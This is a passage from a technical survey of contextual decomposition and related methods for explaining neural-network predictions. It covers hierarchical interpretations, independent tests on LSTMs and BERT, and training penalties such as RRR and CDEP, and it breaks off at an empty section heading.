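The new rule also treats the group and the remainder differently. In the table, everything else gets −2, but it would have received ReLU(−3) = 0 if the user had chosen it as the group. The remainder $\gamma$ is therefore the change that the other features cause when they join the chosen group, including any interaction between the two, rather than the score they would get as a group. Under the averaging rule, the other features get −1 in both cases.

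### How CD compares with running the group alone

In a network that has only weights and ReLUs, with no biases and no max-pooling, the new rules reduce to something simple. At the input, $\beta_0$ is the original input with everything outside the group set to zero. Each linear layer multiplies $\beta$ by $W$ and each ReLU sets its negative entries to zero. The network would take exactly these steps if a user fed it the group by itself. If $g$ is the function that computes the logits and $x_S$ is the input with everything outside the group $S$ set to zero, then

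$$\beta(x) = g(x_S), \qquad \gamma(x) = g(x) - g(x_S)$$

In such a network, a group's surroundings do not affect its CD score. The score equals the isolation score described earlier and has the same weakness of relying on a mostly blank input.

Real networks usually have biases, and many have max-pooling. Singh and colleagues used the image network VGG-16 to compare CD with "build-up", their term for running a patch of an image alone. They describe the two methods as intuitively similar, and the activations were alike in the early layers but visibly different in the later ones. Since VGG-16 consists of convolutional, fully connected, ReLU, max-pooling and dropout layers, the difference must come from the biases and the max-pooling.

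The biases can matter a great deal. Run alone, a group gets the full bias of every neuron, whereas CD gives it a share that depends on its surroundings. Take the three-neuron network from the "not good" example:

$$f = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n + g - 1)$$

The third neuron, which has a bias of −1, detects the negation. Now choose "good" as the group. Each word sends 1 into that neuron, so "good" gets half the bias and ends up with 0.5. Its CD score is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. By the same calculation "not" scores −2, and the two words together score −1.5. The interaction is then

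$$-1.5 - 0.5 + 2 = 0$$

Dividing the bias hides the negation completely, and the word scores equal the Shapley values. Running each word alone would have given 2 and −0.5 for the words and the correct value of −3 for their interaction. This tiny example shows that the revised rules can miss the kind of interaction CD was designed to find, but a trained network may represent negation differently, so how often this happens remains unclear.

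### Building the tree

Even with a good score for any group, somebody has to choose which groups to look at. ACD starts from single features and grows them into larger groups:

1. Create an empty tree and an empty queue. The queue sorts its entries by priority.
2. Compute the CD score of every single feature and put each feature in the queue, with its score as its priority.
3. Take out the groups with the highest priorities. A setting $k$, which Singh and colleagues fixed at 95 for images and 90 for text, controls how close to the top a group has to be.
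4. Add these groups to the tree.
5. Extend each of them by one neighbouring feature, in every possible way. For a phrase this means the word just before or just after it, and for an image patch it means any adjacent pixel.
6. Compute the CD score of each extended group, subtract the score of the group it grew from, and put the extended group in the queue with this difference as its priority.
7. Go back to step 3 until the queue is empty, then return the tree.

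For text, the process stops when it has selected all the words. For images, it runs for a fixed number of rounds and then merges the remaining patches one at a time. The user sees the tree with a CD score at each node. For the phrase "not very good", Singh and colleagues sketch a tree that first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which turns the phrase negative.

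The search is manageable for text because a 20-word sentence needs at most 210 CD scores, one for each unbroken phrase. Images have far more candidates. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues started from 14-by-14 superpixels, blocks of pixels treated as single features.

The priority in step 6 is the change in score when a feature joins:

$$\text{priority}(S \cup \{j\}) = \text{CD}(S \cup \{j\}) - \text{CD}(S)$$

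Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, call this the "CD interaction score". The interaction in the earlier negation test also subtracts the score of the added word. With the invented logits for "not good" as group scores, adding "not" to "good" changes the score from 2 to −1.5, so the CD interaction score is −3.5. Subtracting the −0.5 that "not" contributes by itself gives the negation test's interaction of −3.

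A word with a high score of its own therefore gets a high priority even if it doesn't interact with the phrase, so two unrelated but adjacent compliments can be joined early. The sign also matters, because the published procedure takes the largest signed differences rather than the largest absolute ones. Adding "not" to "good" has a priority of −3.5 in a tree for the positive class, which puts it near the back of the queue, but it is near the front in a tree for the negative class, where the signs are reversed.

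ACD also joins only adjacent features. In "not a film I would call good", any group that contains both "not" and "good" must also contain every word between them, so its score includes their contributions too. Two distant image patches can grow separately but have no joint score until they merge.

The search works with CD or any other method that can score a group. Later researchers also built trees from the top down by splitting the whole input into smaller pieces. Singh and colleagues present ACD as a general technique for many kinds of network, though it later failed on BERT, a larger language model.

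### A film review and a hockey puck

Singh and colleagues used ACD to work out why an LSTM had classified a negative film review as positive. The tree showed that the network had handled two long phrases correctly. It scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive, and "this heartfelt enterprise out of the familiar" as positive until adding "n't lift" made it negative. The mistake appeared only when the two phrases joined and the total turned positive. They concluded that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between the phrases.

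The tree shows the step at which the prediction went wrong, which a list of word scores could not do. But a positive total doesn't prove an interaction. If the praise for the cast scored 2 and the criticism scored −1, the total would be positive even without one. Computing the interaction would distinguish the two explanations.

Singh and colleagues illustrated ACD with a photograph that VGG-16 correctly labelled "puck". ACD picked out several patches, including one on the puck and one on a hockey player's skates. The CD score for "puck" became high only when these two patches merged. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to treat skates as evidence for a puck. Skates would be a spurious feature if someone used the network on photographs unrelated to hockey.

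The finding is plausible and useful, but it comes from one photograph. Covering the skates and checking whether the label changes would test it directly. CD can't replace this test because it can credit a group for signals that never reach the output.

They also ran ACD on every review in the SST validation set and averaged each phrase's score over all its appearances. The top phrases all had the expected sentiment, such as "a pretty amazing accomplishment" for positive and "bleak and desperate" for negative. This is a weak test because it covers only the phrases with the most extreme scores, and even a mediocre method should get their sentiment right.

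### Stability under adversarial attack

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image so that the network assigns it to the wrong class. Singh and colleagues tested whether such changes also disrupt the ACD tree. They ranked the pixels of MNIST digits by the order in which they joined the tree, then correlated the rankings from before and after an attack. For each of five attacks, they averaged the correlations over 100 randomly chosen predictions. For comparison, they built trees with the same search procedure but used occlusion to score the groups.

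| Attack | Trees built with CD | Trees built with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Gradient | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Boundary | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| DeepFool | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The trees built with CD are clearly more stable. Singh and colleagues infer that ACD captures fundamental features of an image and is largely unaffected by the noise that attacks exploit.

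The correlations are better supported than the inference drawn from them. The attack changes the network's prediction, so it must also change something in the network's computation, which a user would want the explanation to reveal. An explanation that stays nearly the same could be missing the cause of the error. High correlations on MNIST could also have a simpler source, because each image is a bright digit on a blank background. A ranking that put the bright pixels first would hardly change under a small attack, but it would contain no information about the network. Running the same test on a network with random weights would show how much of the stability comes from the images.

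### Eleven students

The most direct evidence on whether ACD helps people comes from a survey of 11 graduate students at UC Berkeley, where the researchers worked. The students, who had all taken a machine learning class, compared ACD with plain CD, integrated gradients and occlusion on the SST, MNIST and ImageNet datasets.

In the first task, the students had to tell a good model from a weakened copy. Singh and colleagues made the copies by shuffling a random 25% of the weights in the SST and MNIST networks and 0.8% in VGG-16. This lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on SST and from 42.8%, already low for VGG-16, to 32.3% on ImageNet. Each question showed how both models had handled two examples. Each model got one right and one wrong, so the students couldn't pick the model with more correct answers. Every student answered three questions for each method on each dataset, 36 in all.

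On SST, students did better than guessing only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not, so the study gives no clear evidence that the tree helps with text. On MNIST, all methods performed about equally. On ImageNet, students did better than guessing only with ACD, but the p-values for its lead over the other methods ranged from 0.07 to 0.15, which Singh and colleagues call "only statistically suggestive". The 2021 chapter repeats that ACD "substantially outperforms" the other methods on ImageNet but omits the p-values.

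With 11 students and three questions, each result rests on 33 answers. Even if these were independent, a method would need at least 22 correct to beat guessing at the usual 5% level, and two methods would have to differ by about 20 percentage points. So the study could detect only large effects, and its null results do not show that the methods are equally good. The answers weren't independent, because all the students saw the same three sets of examples. More students would have made the result more precise for those examples without showing whether it holds for others.

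The weakened models were also artificial, made by shuffling weights. This probably made their explanations look noisy, and students may have learned to spot the noise. Someone choosing between two real models is more likely to have one that has learned a spurious feature, and its explanations could look tidy.

These problems are common in the field. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of AI explanations and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size and 68.2% drew conclusions about people or users in general. The abstract of the ACD paper also generalises in this way when it states that ACD "enables users" to identify the more accurate of two networks. Most researchers, however, never test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable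 AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers by keyword and found a human evaluation in 128 (0.7%). They also criticise studies that use students in place of the intended users.

### Whether trust is a good measure

In the second task, the students ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the model. ACD did much better here, with an average rank of 3.5 on ImageNet, where 4 is the best possible. Its lead was significant over every other method on SST and ImageNet (p < 0.005), and over occlusion on MNIST.

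But the students saw only correct predictions from the better model, so more trust always counted as a better result. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that a rise in trust means little unless the researchers know how trustworthy the model is and vary it. A good explanation should lower people's trust in a bad model. Miller also distinguishes the trust people report from the trust they demonstrate by relying on a model when they have something to lose, and the students only reported theirs. The students could probably also recognise ACD, because its image explanations had an extra row showing groups of pixels, and some may have preferred it simply because it looked more thorough.

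Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That makes trust relevant to whether people will adopt a system, but it doesn't show that their trust is justified. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that explanations can also help people recognise wrong predictions, a use neglected by researchers who aim only to increase trust. Both of the main ACD examples are of this kind, since the film review exposed an error and the puck exposed a questionable shortcut. Each should make a user trust the network less.

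*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) recommends measuring how well people perform a task with and without the explanation. The model-choice task comes close to this because it has a right answer and varies the quality of the model, so it is the better measure of whether ACD is useful. On ImageNet, the students did no better than guessing with three of the four methods, and ACD's lead over those three could have been due to chance.

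## Independent tests and revised versions, 2019–2020

The early tests mostly compared CD's scores with a linear model, sentiment labels or students' opinions. None of these gives the correct answer for a particular network, because nobody knows exactly what a trained sentiment network does with each word. In 2019, other researchers began testing CD on networks whose behaviour they knew in advance, and rewriting those of its rules they considered wrong.

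### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained tiny LSTMs on sequences of random numbers, two of which arrived through a separate input that marked them as the ones to use. Some networks had to output the sum of the two, $n_a + n_b$, and others the difference, $n_a - n_b$, where $n_a$ comes first in the sequence. The task determines the correct scores, so each marked number in the addition task should get a score proportional to its value, and in subtraction the second number's score should have the opposite sign. Unmarked numbers should get zero in both tasks.

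An LSTM with one hidden unit and 17 trainable parameters can solve either task. Only about half of the addition networks and a third of the subtraction networks learned the task at all, but the researchers collected 50 networks per task that made almost no errors. For each explanation method, they measured how closely the scores of the two marked numbers correlated with their values, and what share of the total score, ignoring signs, went to those two numbers.

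| Method | Add: first number | Add: second number | Add: share | Subtract: first number | Subtract: second number | Subtract: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| LRP-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP-half | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
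| LRP-prop | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP-abs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
| CD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

The four versions of LRP differ in how they divide relevance when a gate multiplies a signal. LRP-all gives all the relevance to the signal, LRP-half splits it equally between the gate and the signal, and the other two split it in proportion to their values, one using signed values and the other absolute values.

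Arras and colleagues called CD unreliable because it failed badly on subtraction, although it was almost perfect on addition. Addition doesn't depend on order, so a network can solve it by summing the marked inputs as they arrive. To subtract, a network has to use its gates to track whether a marked number has already appeared. Word order matters in language too, so Arras and colleagues treat subtraction as a minimum requirement for trusting a method on an LSTM. In the subtraction test, CD assigned half of its total score to irrelevant numbers, and its correlation with the first number had the wrong sign on average, though it varied a lot between networks.

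A coding error is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers used Murdoch's own code and changed only the line that decided where a phrase ends, and this change improved CD's results in all their experiments. They suspect the problem lies in the gates, because a gate that is almost fully open or closed barely responds to its inputs, and CD may divide the gate's value among those inputs inaccurately.

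CD's rule for products may also contribute to its error on the second number. A marked number counts negatively only because another marked number came before it, so the minus sign is a joint effect of the two, and CD assigns joint effects to the remainder. CD could therefore score the second number incorrectly even when working as designed. This wouldn't explain its scores for the first number or the irrelevant ones.

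### How much the arithmetic test proves

Three of the four researchers had helped to devise LRP-all, which performed best. They had little room to favour it because the task fixes the right answers, but a different method can do best on a different task. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, report that LRP-all gets worse at arithmetic when the LSTM has more memory cells, perhaps because larger networks also store numbers in their gates. They also describe a simple game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM trained to predict the final reward used the moneybag to open its input gate. LRP-all gives gates no credit, so it gave the moneybag none. LRP-half and LRP-prop, which had failed at arithmetic, did give it credit.

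Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs by hand. One detects certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Gradient times input and the version of LRP that gives gates no credit had both passed the subtraction test, but here they scored only the last letter of the input and missed the earlier letter in the pair. All five methods that Hao tested failed on at least some of the networks. Hao did not test CD but recommends testing it in the same way.

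Passing the arithmetic test therefore proves little, but failing it is more serious, because a method that can't explain an LSTM with 17 parameters gives little reason to trust it on one with millions. The test doesn't show how often CD goes wrong on real text, and the same researchers found that CD did well there. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, starting with the words that a method scored highest for the correct class, and measured how far accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0 and one version of occlusion, which measures nearly the same thing as this word-removal test, scores 100. LRP-all scored 97, CD 92 and gradient times input 66. CD was weaker at finding words that had misled the network. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring words from misclassified sentences to see whether accuracy recovered,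 CD scored 36 and LRP-all 49.

Arras and colleagues objected to judging an LSTM's word scores against a linear model's coefficients. The linear model ignores context, so a correct LSTM score may have to differ from the linear coefficient. They extended the objection to the phrase tests, because people who label a phrase on its own also ignore the sentence around it.

### The case for scores that ignore context

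In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) made nearly the opposite criticism, that CD's scores depended too much on context. They set out two conditions for the scores in a tree such as ACD's. Here $\phi(p, x)$ is the score of phrase $p$ in sentence $x$.

The first condition is non-additivity, meaning a phrase's score should not just be the sum of its words' scores. Otherwise, the tree would show no interactions. CD and ACD both meet this condition.

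The second is context independence, the property that a phrase's score stays the same when the words around it change:

$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$$

for any two sentences $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain $p$. The argument for it starts from the definition of an interaction, which compares a combined phrase with its parts on their own. If the score of "good" already includes some of the effect of "not", subtracting it also removes some of the interaction. This is what happened in the three-neuron network, where ACD's bias rule hid the negation.

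CD breaks the second condition at its activation functions, where each input's share depends on the others. ACD's ReLU rule uses only the group's own part, so it causes no such problem, but its bias rule does. Suppose a neuron has a bias of 2 and the chosen group contributes 3 to it. If everything else contributes −1, the group gets three quarters of the bias:

$$3 + \frac{3}{3+1} \times 2 = 4.5$$

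If everything else contributes 3, the group gets only half:

$$3 + \frac{3}{3+3} \times 2 = 4$$

The group hasn't changed, but its score has.

### Two repairs: SOC and SCD

Jin and colleagues' solution is to average over many contexts. Ideally, they would take every sentence that contains the phrase and measure how much the output falls, on average, when they mask the phrase:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\big]$$

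Here $s$ is the network's output for a class and $x \setminus p$ is the sentence with the phrase masked. Most phrases are too rare for this, so the researchers train a language model to generate plausible contexts. They replace only the $N$ words nearest the phrase.

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) applies this idea directly. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with one neighbour on each side, it asks the language model for other words that could stand in place of "is" and "interesting". For each new sentence, it runs the network with and without "very" and records the difference. The score is the average over $K$ samples:

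$$\phi_{\text{SOC}}(p, x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[s\big(x^{(k)}\big) - s\big(x^{(k)} \setminus p\big)\Big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the sentence with its $k$th set of sampled neighbours. SOC needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works with any model. (It later became a training penalty as well.)

With the invented logits for "not good", ordinary occlusion gives "good" a score of −1. If the language model produces a neutral word in place of "not" three times out of four, and "not" itself the fourth time, "good" adds 2 three times and −1 once, so its average score under SOC is 1.25. That is closer to the 2 it would get alone, but still includes some negation. SOC measures the effect of "good" in typical surroundings, which differs somewhat from its effect alone.

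Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) makes the same change inside the network. At each activation function $\sigma$, CD averages the effect of the phrase's part $\beta$ alone and its effect on top of the remainder $\gamma$ from the actual sentence. SCD keeps only the second effect and averages it over sampled contexts:

$$\beta' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\sigma\big(h^{(k)}\big) - \sigma\big(h^{(k)} - \beta\big)\Big]$$

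where $h^{(k)}$ is the neuron's total input when the network reads sample $k$. Take tanh with $\beta = 1$, and suppose that the rest of the sentence contributes −2, 0 and 1 in three samples. The differences are 0.20, 0.76 and 0.20, so the share is 0.39 whatever the original sentence contributed.

SCD treats the products in an LSTM in the same way, so it assigns the phrase an average of the mixed products that CD left in the remainder. It does not decompose the softmax or, for short phrases, the normalising terms in BERT.

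Neither method meets the second condition completely. Jin and colleagues used $N = 10$ and $K = 20$, so in a long review the distant words stay in place. The repairs also require a lot of computation. With 20 samples and two runs per sample, SOC runs the network 40 times per phrase, or 8,400 times for all 210 phrases of a 20-word sentence.

### Results on BERT and an LSTM

Jin and colleagues tested the repairs on an LSTM and on BERT, a 12-layer transformer language model that combines information from all the words in a sentence at every layer. They did not use SST's sentiment ratings for phrases in training. The table shows how well each method's phrase scores correlated with those ratings. GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with Shapley values.

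| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |

CD and ACD are the two worst methods on BERT. Neither originally had rules for attention layers, so their poor results may be partly due to how Jin and colleagues extended them. SCD nearly doubles CD's correlation but only matches GradSHAP. SOC, the simpler of the two revised methods, is clearly the best on BERT.

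On the LSTM, feeding the phrase to the network by itself scored 0.56, well above CD's 0.47 and level with the two repairs. This method needs one run of the network and no mathematics. Jin and colleagues point out that earlier papers had neglected it. On this evidence, most of the work on decomposing LSTMs since 2018 did not improve phrase scores.

They do give a reason not to rely on feeding in phrases alone. They trained another LSTM with extra examples, each a single word with the wrong label. It classified full reviews as accurately as before, but feeding in phrases alone now gave a correlation of only 0.09, and −0.38 for single words against a linear model. SOC and SCD stayed above 0.55 on phrases and 0.60 on words. A network's response to a fragment can therefore be a poor guide to how it treats the same words in a sentence. Nobody trains sentiment networks this way in practice, so the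 experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations by how much each made them trust the model. SOC ranked above ACD and GradSHAP on BERT, and SCD ranked above CD on an LSTM that identified relations between people and organisations. These rankings have the same weakness as the trust rankings in the ACD study.

### Should a score depend on context?

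The two criticisms of CD are in tension. Jin and colleagues want scores that don't change with context, while Arras and colleagues object to benchmarks that ignore it. Jin and colleagues' study uses such benchmarks, comparing word scores with a linear model and phrase scores with ratings of isolated phrases. Both benchmarks favor context-independent scores. A method that ignored the network and looked up each phrase in a sentiment dictionary might do even better on them.

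The subtraction task shows that no method can fully satisfy both groups. This follows from the definitions, and neither group ran the comparison. Suppose one of the marked numbers is 0.7. It adds 0.7 to the answer if it comes first and subtracts 0.7 if it comes second. Across contexts where it comes first and second equally often, its average effect is zero. A perfectly context-independent score would therefore be zero and fail the test.

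Using the context seems better justified when explaining a single prediction. Someone who asks why a network rejected a particular loan application wants to know what each item did in that application, and its average effect in other applications is a poor substitute. Jin and colleagues partly concede this, writing that context independence makes their task one of global explanation, which describes a network's behaviour over many inputs.

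They reply that a tree can still explain a single prediction, and this argument is reasonable for trees. A reader of a tree wants to see what changes when two parts combine, so each part's score must exclude the effect of combining them. That effect appears higher in the tree, where "not" joins "good". This works only if the top of the tree reflects the network's actual output for the sentence. A plain list of word scores has no higher level, so its scores must include the context from the start.

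CD falls between the two, since the surrounding words affect its scores but the scores don't measure the phrase's role in the sentence either.

### Letting the user choose the products

Jumelet and colleagues' Generalised CD lets the user decide which of the 15 products in an LSTM's memory update count towards the phrase. When it averages over orderings, it also places the bias in every position instead of always putting it first.

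Their standard choice adds two products to CD's five, in both of which the content comes from the phrase and the gate's share comes from other words:

$$f^\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1} \quad\text{and}\quad i^\gamma \odot g^\beta$$

When the phrase instead opens a gate for other words' content, the product stays in the remainder. (They also credit the product of two biases to the phrase while the network is processing it.) Their reason comes from grammar. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb's form depends only on "boys", but the words in between determine when the network needs that information. With the first extra product, the whole forget gate acts on the phrase's memory. In the earlier example of a phrase followed by ten more words, the phrase would now keep 60% of its memory, as in the network itself, instead of 4%.

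The researchers applied this to a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They first tested whether the model preferred the correct verb form in sentences with two nouns, then repeated the test using only part of the decomposed output. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Subject and second noun | Full output | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without biases |
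|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases alone almost always favour a singular verb. When the subject is plural, its contribution alone is enough to get the verb right, and ignoring the rest of the sentence even helps. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and predicts a plural only when the subject provides evidence for it. The plural verbs in these tests were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones, so frequency alone doesn't explain the default.

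They found a similar default for gender, using sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", where the next word could be "he" or "she". The network gave "he" the higher probability in every sentence about two men and in 1.2% of those about two women. CD also shows which earlier noun the pronoun came from, which the output can't show. Male nouns mainly supported "he" and female nouns "she", so the network did link pronouns to people of the right gender, but its biases favoured "he" everywhere. When job titles replaced the gendered nouns, "he" was the more probable word 84.6% of the time even when both jobs were stereotypically female, like "nurse". For gender, the default was also the more common word, as "he" appeared nearly four times as often as "she" in training.

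The direction of these findings is more certain than their size. The percentages come from sorting products into groups, and nobody removed the biases from the network to test their effect. The percentages also depend on the rule for orderings. For sentences with two singular nouns, the subject without biases gives the correct verb 72.7% of the time if the bias takes every position, but 14.8% if the bias always comes first, as in the original CD. Both versions show the singular default, but they give very different estimates of its strength.

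### How LSTMs learn to combine phrases

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used CD to study training itself. They wanted to know whether an LSTM learns long-range patterns directly or builds them from shorter pieces it already knows. For two groups of words $A$ and $B$, they run CD on each separately and on both together, and compute

$$\text{DI}(A, B) = \frac{\lVert \beta^{A \cup B} - (\beta^A + \beta^B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta^{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

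They call this decompositional interdependence. The numerator is the size of the interaction from the negation test, computed on the whole hidden state instead of one logit. The denominator is the size of the pair's joint contribution. With the logits for "not good", the ratio would be 3 divided by 1.5, or 2. It is zero if the two groups don't interact.

In an LSTM trained on English text without grammatical labels, words that were closer in a sentence's grammatical structure tended to have higher interdependence. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one grammatical link from "questions" and four from "the". Because neighbouring words interact more, Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs that were equally far apart in the sentence, and the pattern held.

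They then built an artificial language in which the symbols were random, except that an opening symbol predicted a closing symbol several places later, much as "either" predicts "or". In one version, the sequences between the opening and closing symbols also appeared often elsewhere, so the network could memorise them. In the other, they appeared only between those symbols.

Networks trained with familiar sequences learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but failed when the sequence in between was new. CD suggested that they had learned the link between the opening and closing symbols rather than only memorising whole strings. When Saphra and Lopez isolated the opening symbol's contribution, it predicted the closing symbol earlier in training than in the other networks. The prediction failed on new sequences because the opening symbol interacted strongly with the familiar sequence,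 and this interaction kept growing during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn from the bottom up, using short sequences they know as scaffolding for longer patterns. An earlier version of the study, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), also reports that even on familiar sequences, these networks reached lower peak performance and got worse with too much training.

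Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that faster learning alone would be weak evidence for scaffolding. A predictable sequence produces small errors, so it interferes less with the training signal from the closing symbol. The argument therefore depends on the interaction scores, which are sensitive to context because CD is. Saphra and Lopez also acknowledge that other words might influence $\beta^A$, in which case some of the measured interdependence comes from CD's rules. Comparing two networks with the same measure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if their gates behave differently.

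## Penalizing explanations during training, 2017–2020

An explanation can show that a network relies on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. The skates in the hockey puck photograph may be an example. One way to correct this reliance is to include the explanation in the training loss. The user marks features that should not matter, and the loss rises when their attribution scores move away from zero. Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) does this with CD scores. It followed a simpler method that uses gradients.

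### Right for the right reasons

The gradient method, RRR, takes its name from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). The user supplies a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

$$L = \sum_n\sum_k -y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

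The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small, a common way to reduce overfitting. The middle term is new and grows with the output's sensitivity to the masked features.

Ross and colleagues also considered forcing the gradients of relevant features to be large, but decided against it because those gradients should often be small when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be. They sum the log probabilities over all classes because this gave slightly more stable results. It follows from the formula that, with two classes, this sum makes the penalty vanish when the network gives each class a probability of exactly ½ and makes it strongest for confident predictions.

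Their first test used images of 5 by 5 pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners were always the same colour and the three top-middle pixels were always all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule. When the researchers masked the corners, the network switched to the other rule. The switch required masks for about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or 50 if every training batch included some masked examples.

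They also planted misleading features in real data. In Decoy MNIST, each handwritten digit has a grey square in a random corner, whose shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network scored 96% on the normal digits but 55% on the decoy test images, and masking the squares restored its normal accuracy. In another test, they added four measurements of iris flowers to data about breast tumours. The network averaged 92% accuracy with the flower data and 81% without it in the test set. After training with the penalty, removing the flower data made almost no difference.

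A setting like $\lambda_1$ is usually chosen by accuracy on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the same spurious feature, the most accurate choice may be no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger penalty reduced the network to guessing.

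Making a mask also requires someone to know which features the network should ignore. For cases where nobody knows, the researchers trained a series of networks, each with a penalty on the features that had the largest gradients in the earlier ones. An expert could then choose among networks that reach similar accuracy using different features. On Decoy MNIST, one round of this restored normal accuracy without any human masks.

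### Expected gradients

A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters, as on the flat part of $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, and RRR would add no penalty there. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* and propose penalizing a version of integrated gradients instead.

Integrated gradients itself is too slow to compute at every training step, and with a black baseline, black pixels always score zero. Expected gradients draws the baseline $x'$ at random from the training data $D$, and the point along the path at random too:

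$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right]$$

A single random draw gives a poor estimate for any one example, but the errors average out over many training steps. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough, which adds one gradient call to each step.

They used the scores for more than switching features off. One penalty encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar scores, another does the same for related genes, and a third concentrates the scores on a few features. None of these penalties requires a mask. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the pixel penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered it from 93% to 85% on clean images. A weaker penalty kept accuracy on clean images at 92.5% but gave only modest protection against noise.

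### The CDEP loss

CDEP replaces the gradient with a CD score. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, train the network to find

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \sum_i\sum_c -y_{i,c}\log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \mathrm{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\big\rVert_1$$

The first double sum is again the classification loss, over examples $i$ and classes $c$. In the second, $S$ runs over the feature groups the user has marked in example $i$. The relevant part $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the group's CD score, one number per class, and $\mathrm{expl}_{x_{i,S}}$ is the score the user wants it to have. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences across classes, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight these differences get.

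Suppose a patch in a photograph has a CD score of 0.8 for "benign" and −0.3 for "malignant", and the user wants both to be zero. The penalty for that image is then $1.1\lambda$. The user could instead set a target above zero to make the network rely more on a feature, or mark a group of pixels whose joint effect matters.

Rieger and colleagues also apply a softmax to the CD scores to make them easier to compare with the targets, although the formula omits this step. This makes a zero target harder to interpret, because a softmax never returns exactly zero. For example, a softmax over two classes turns raw scores of 0 and 0 into ½ and ½.

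### Speed and memory

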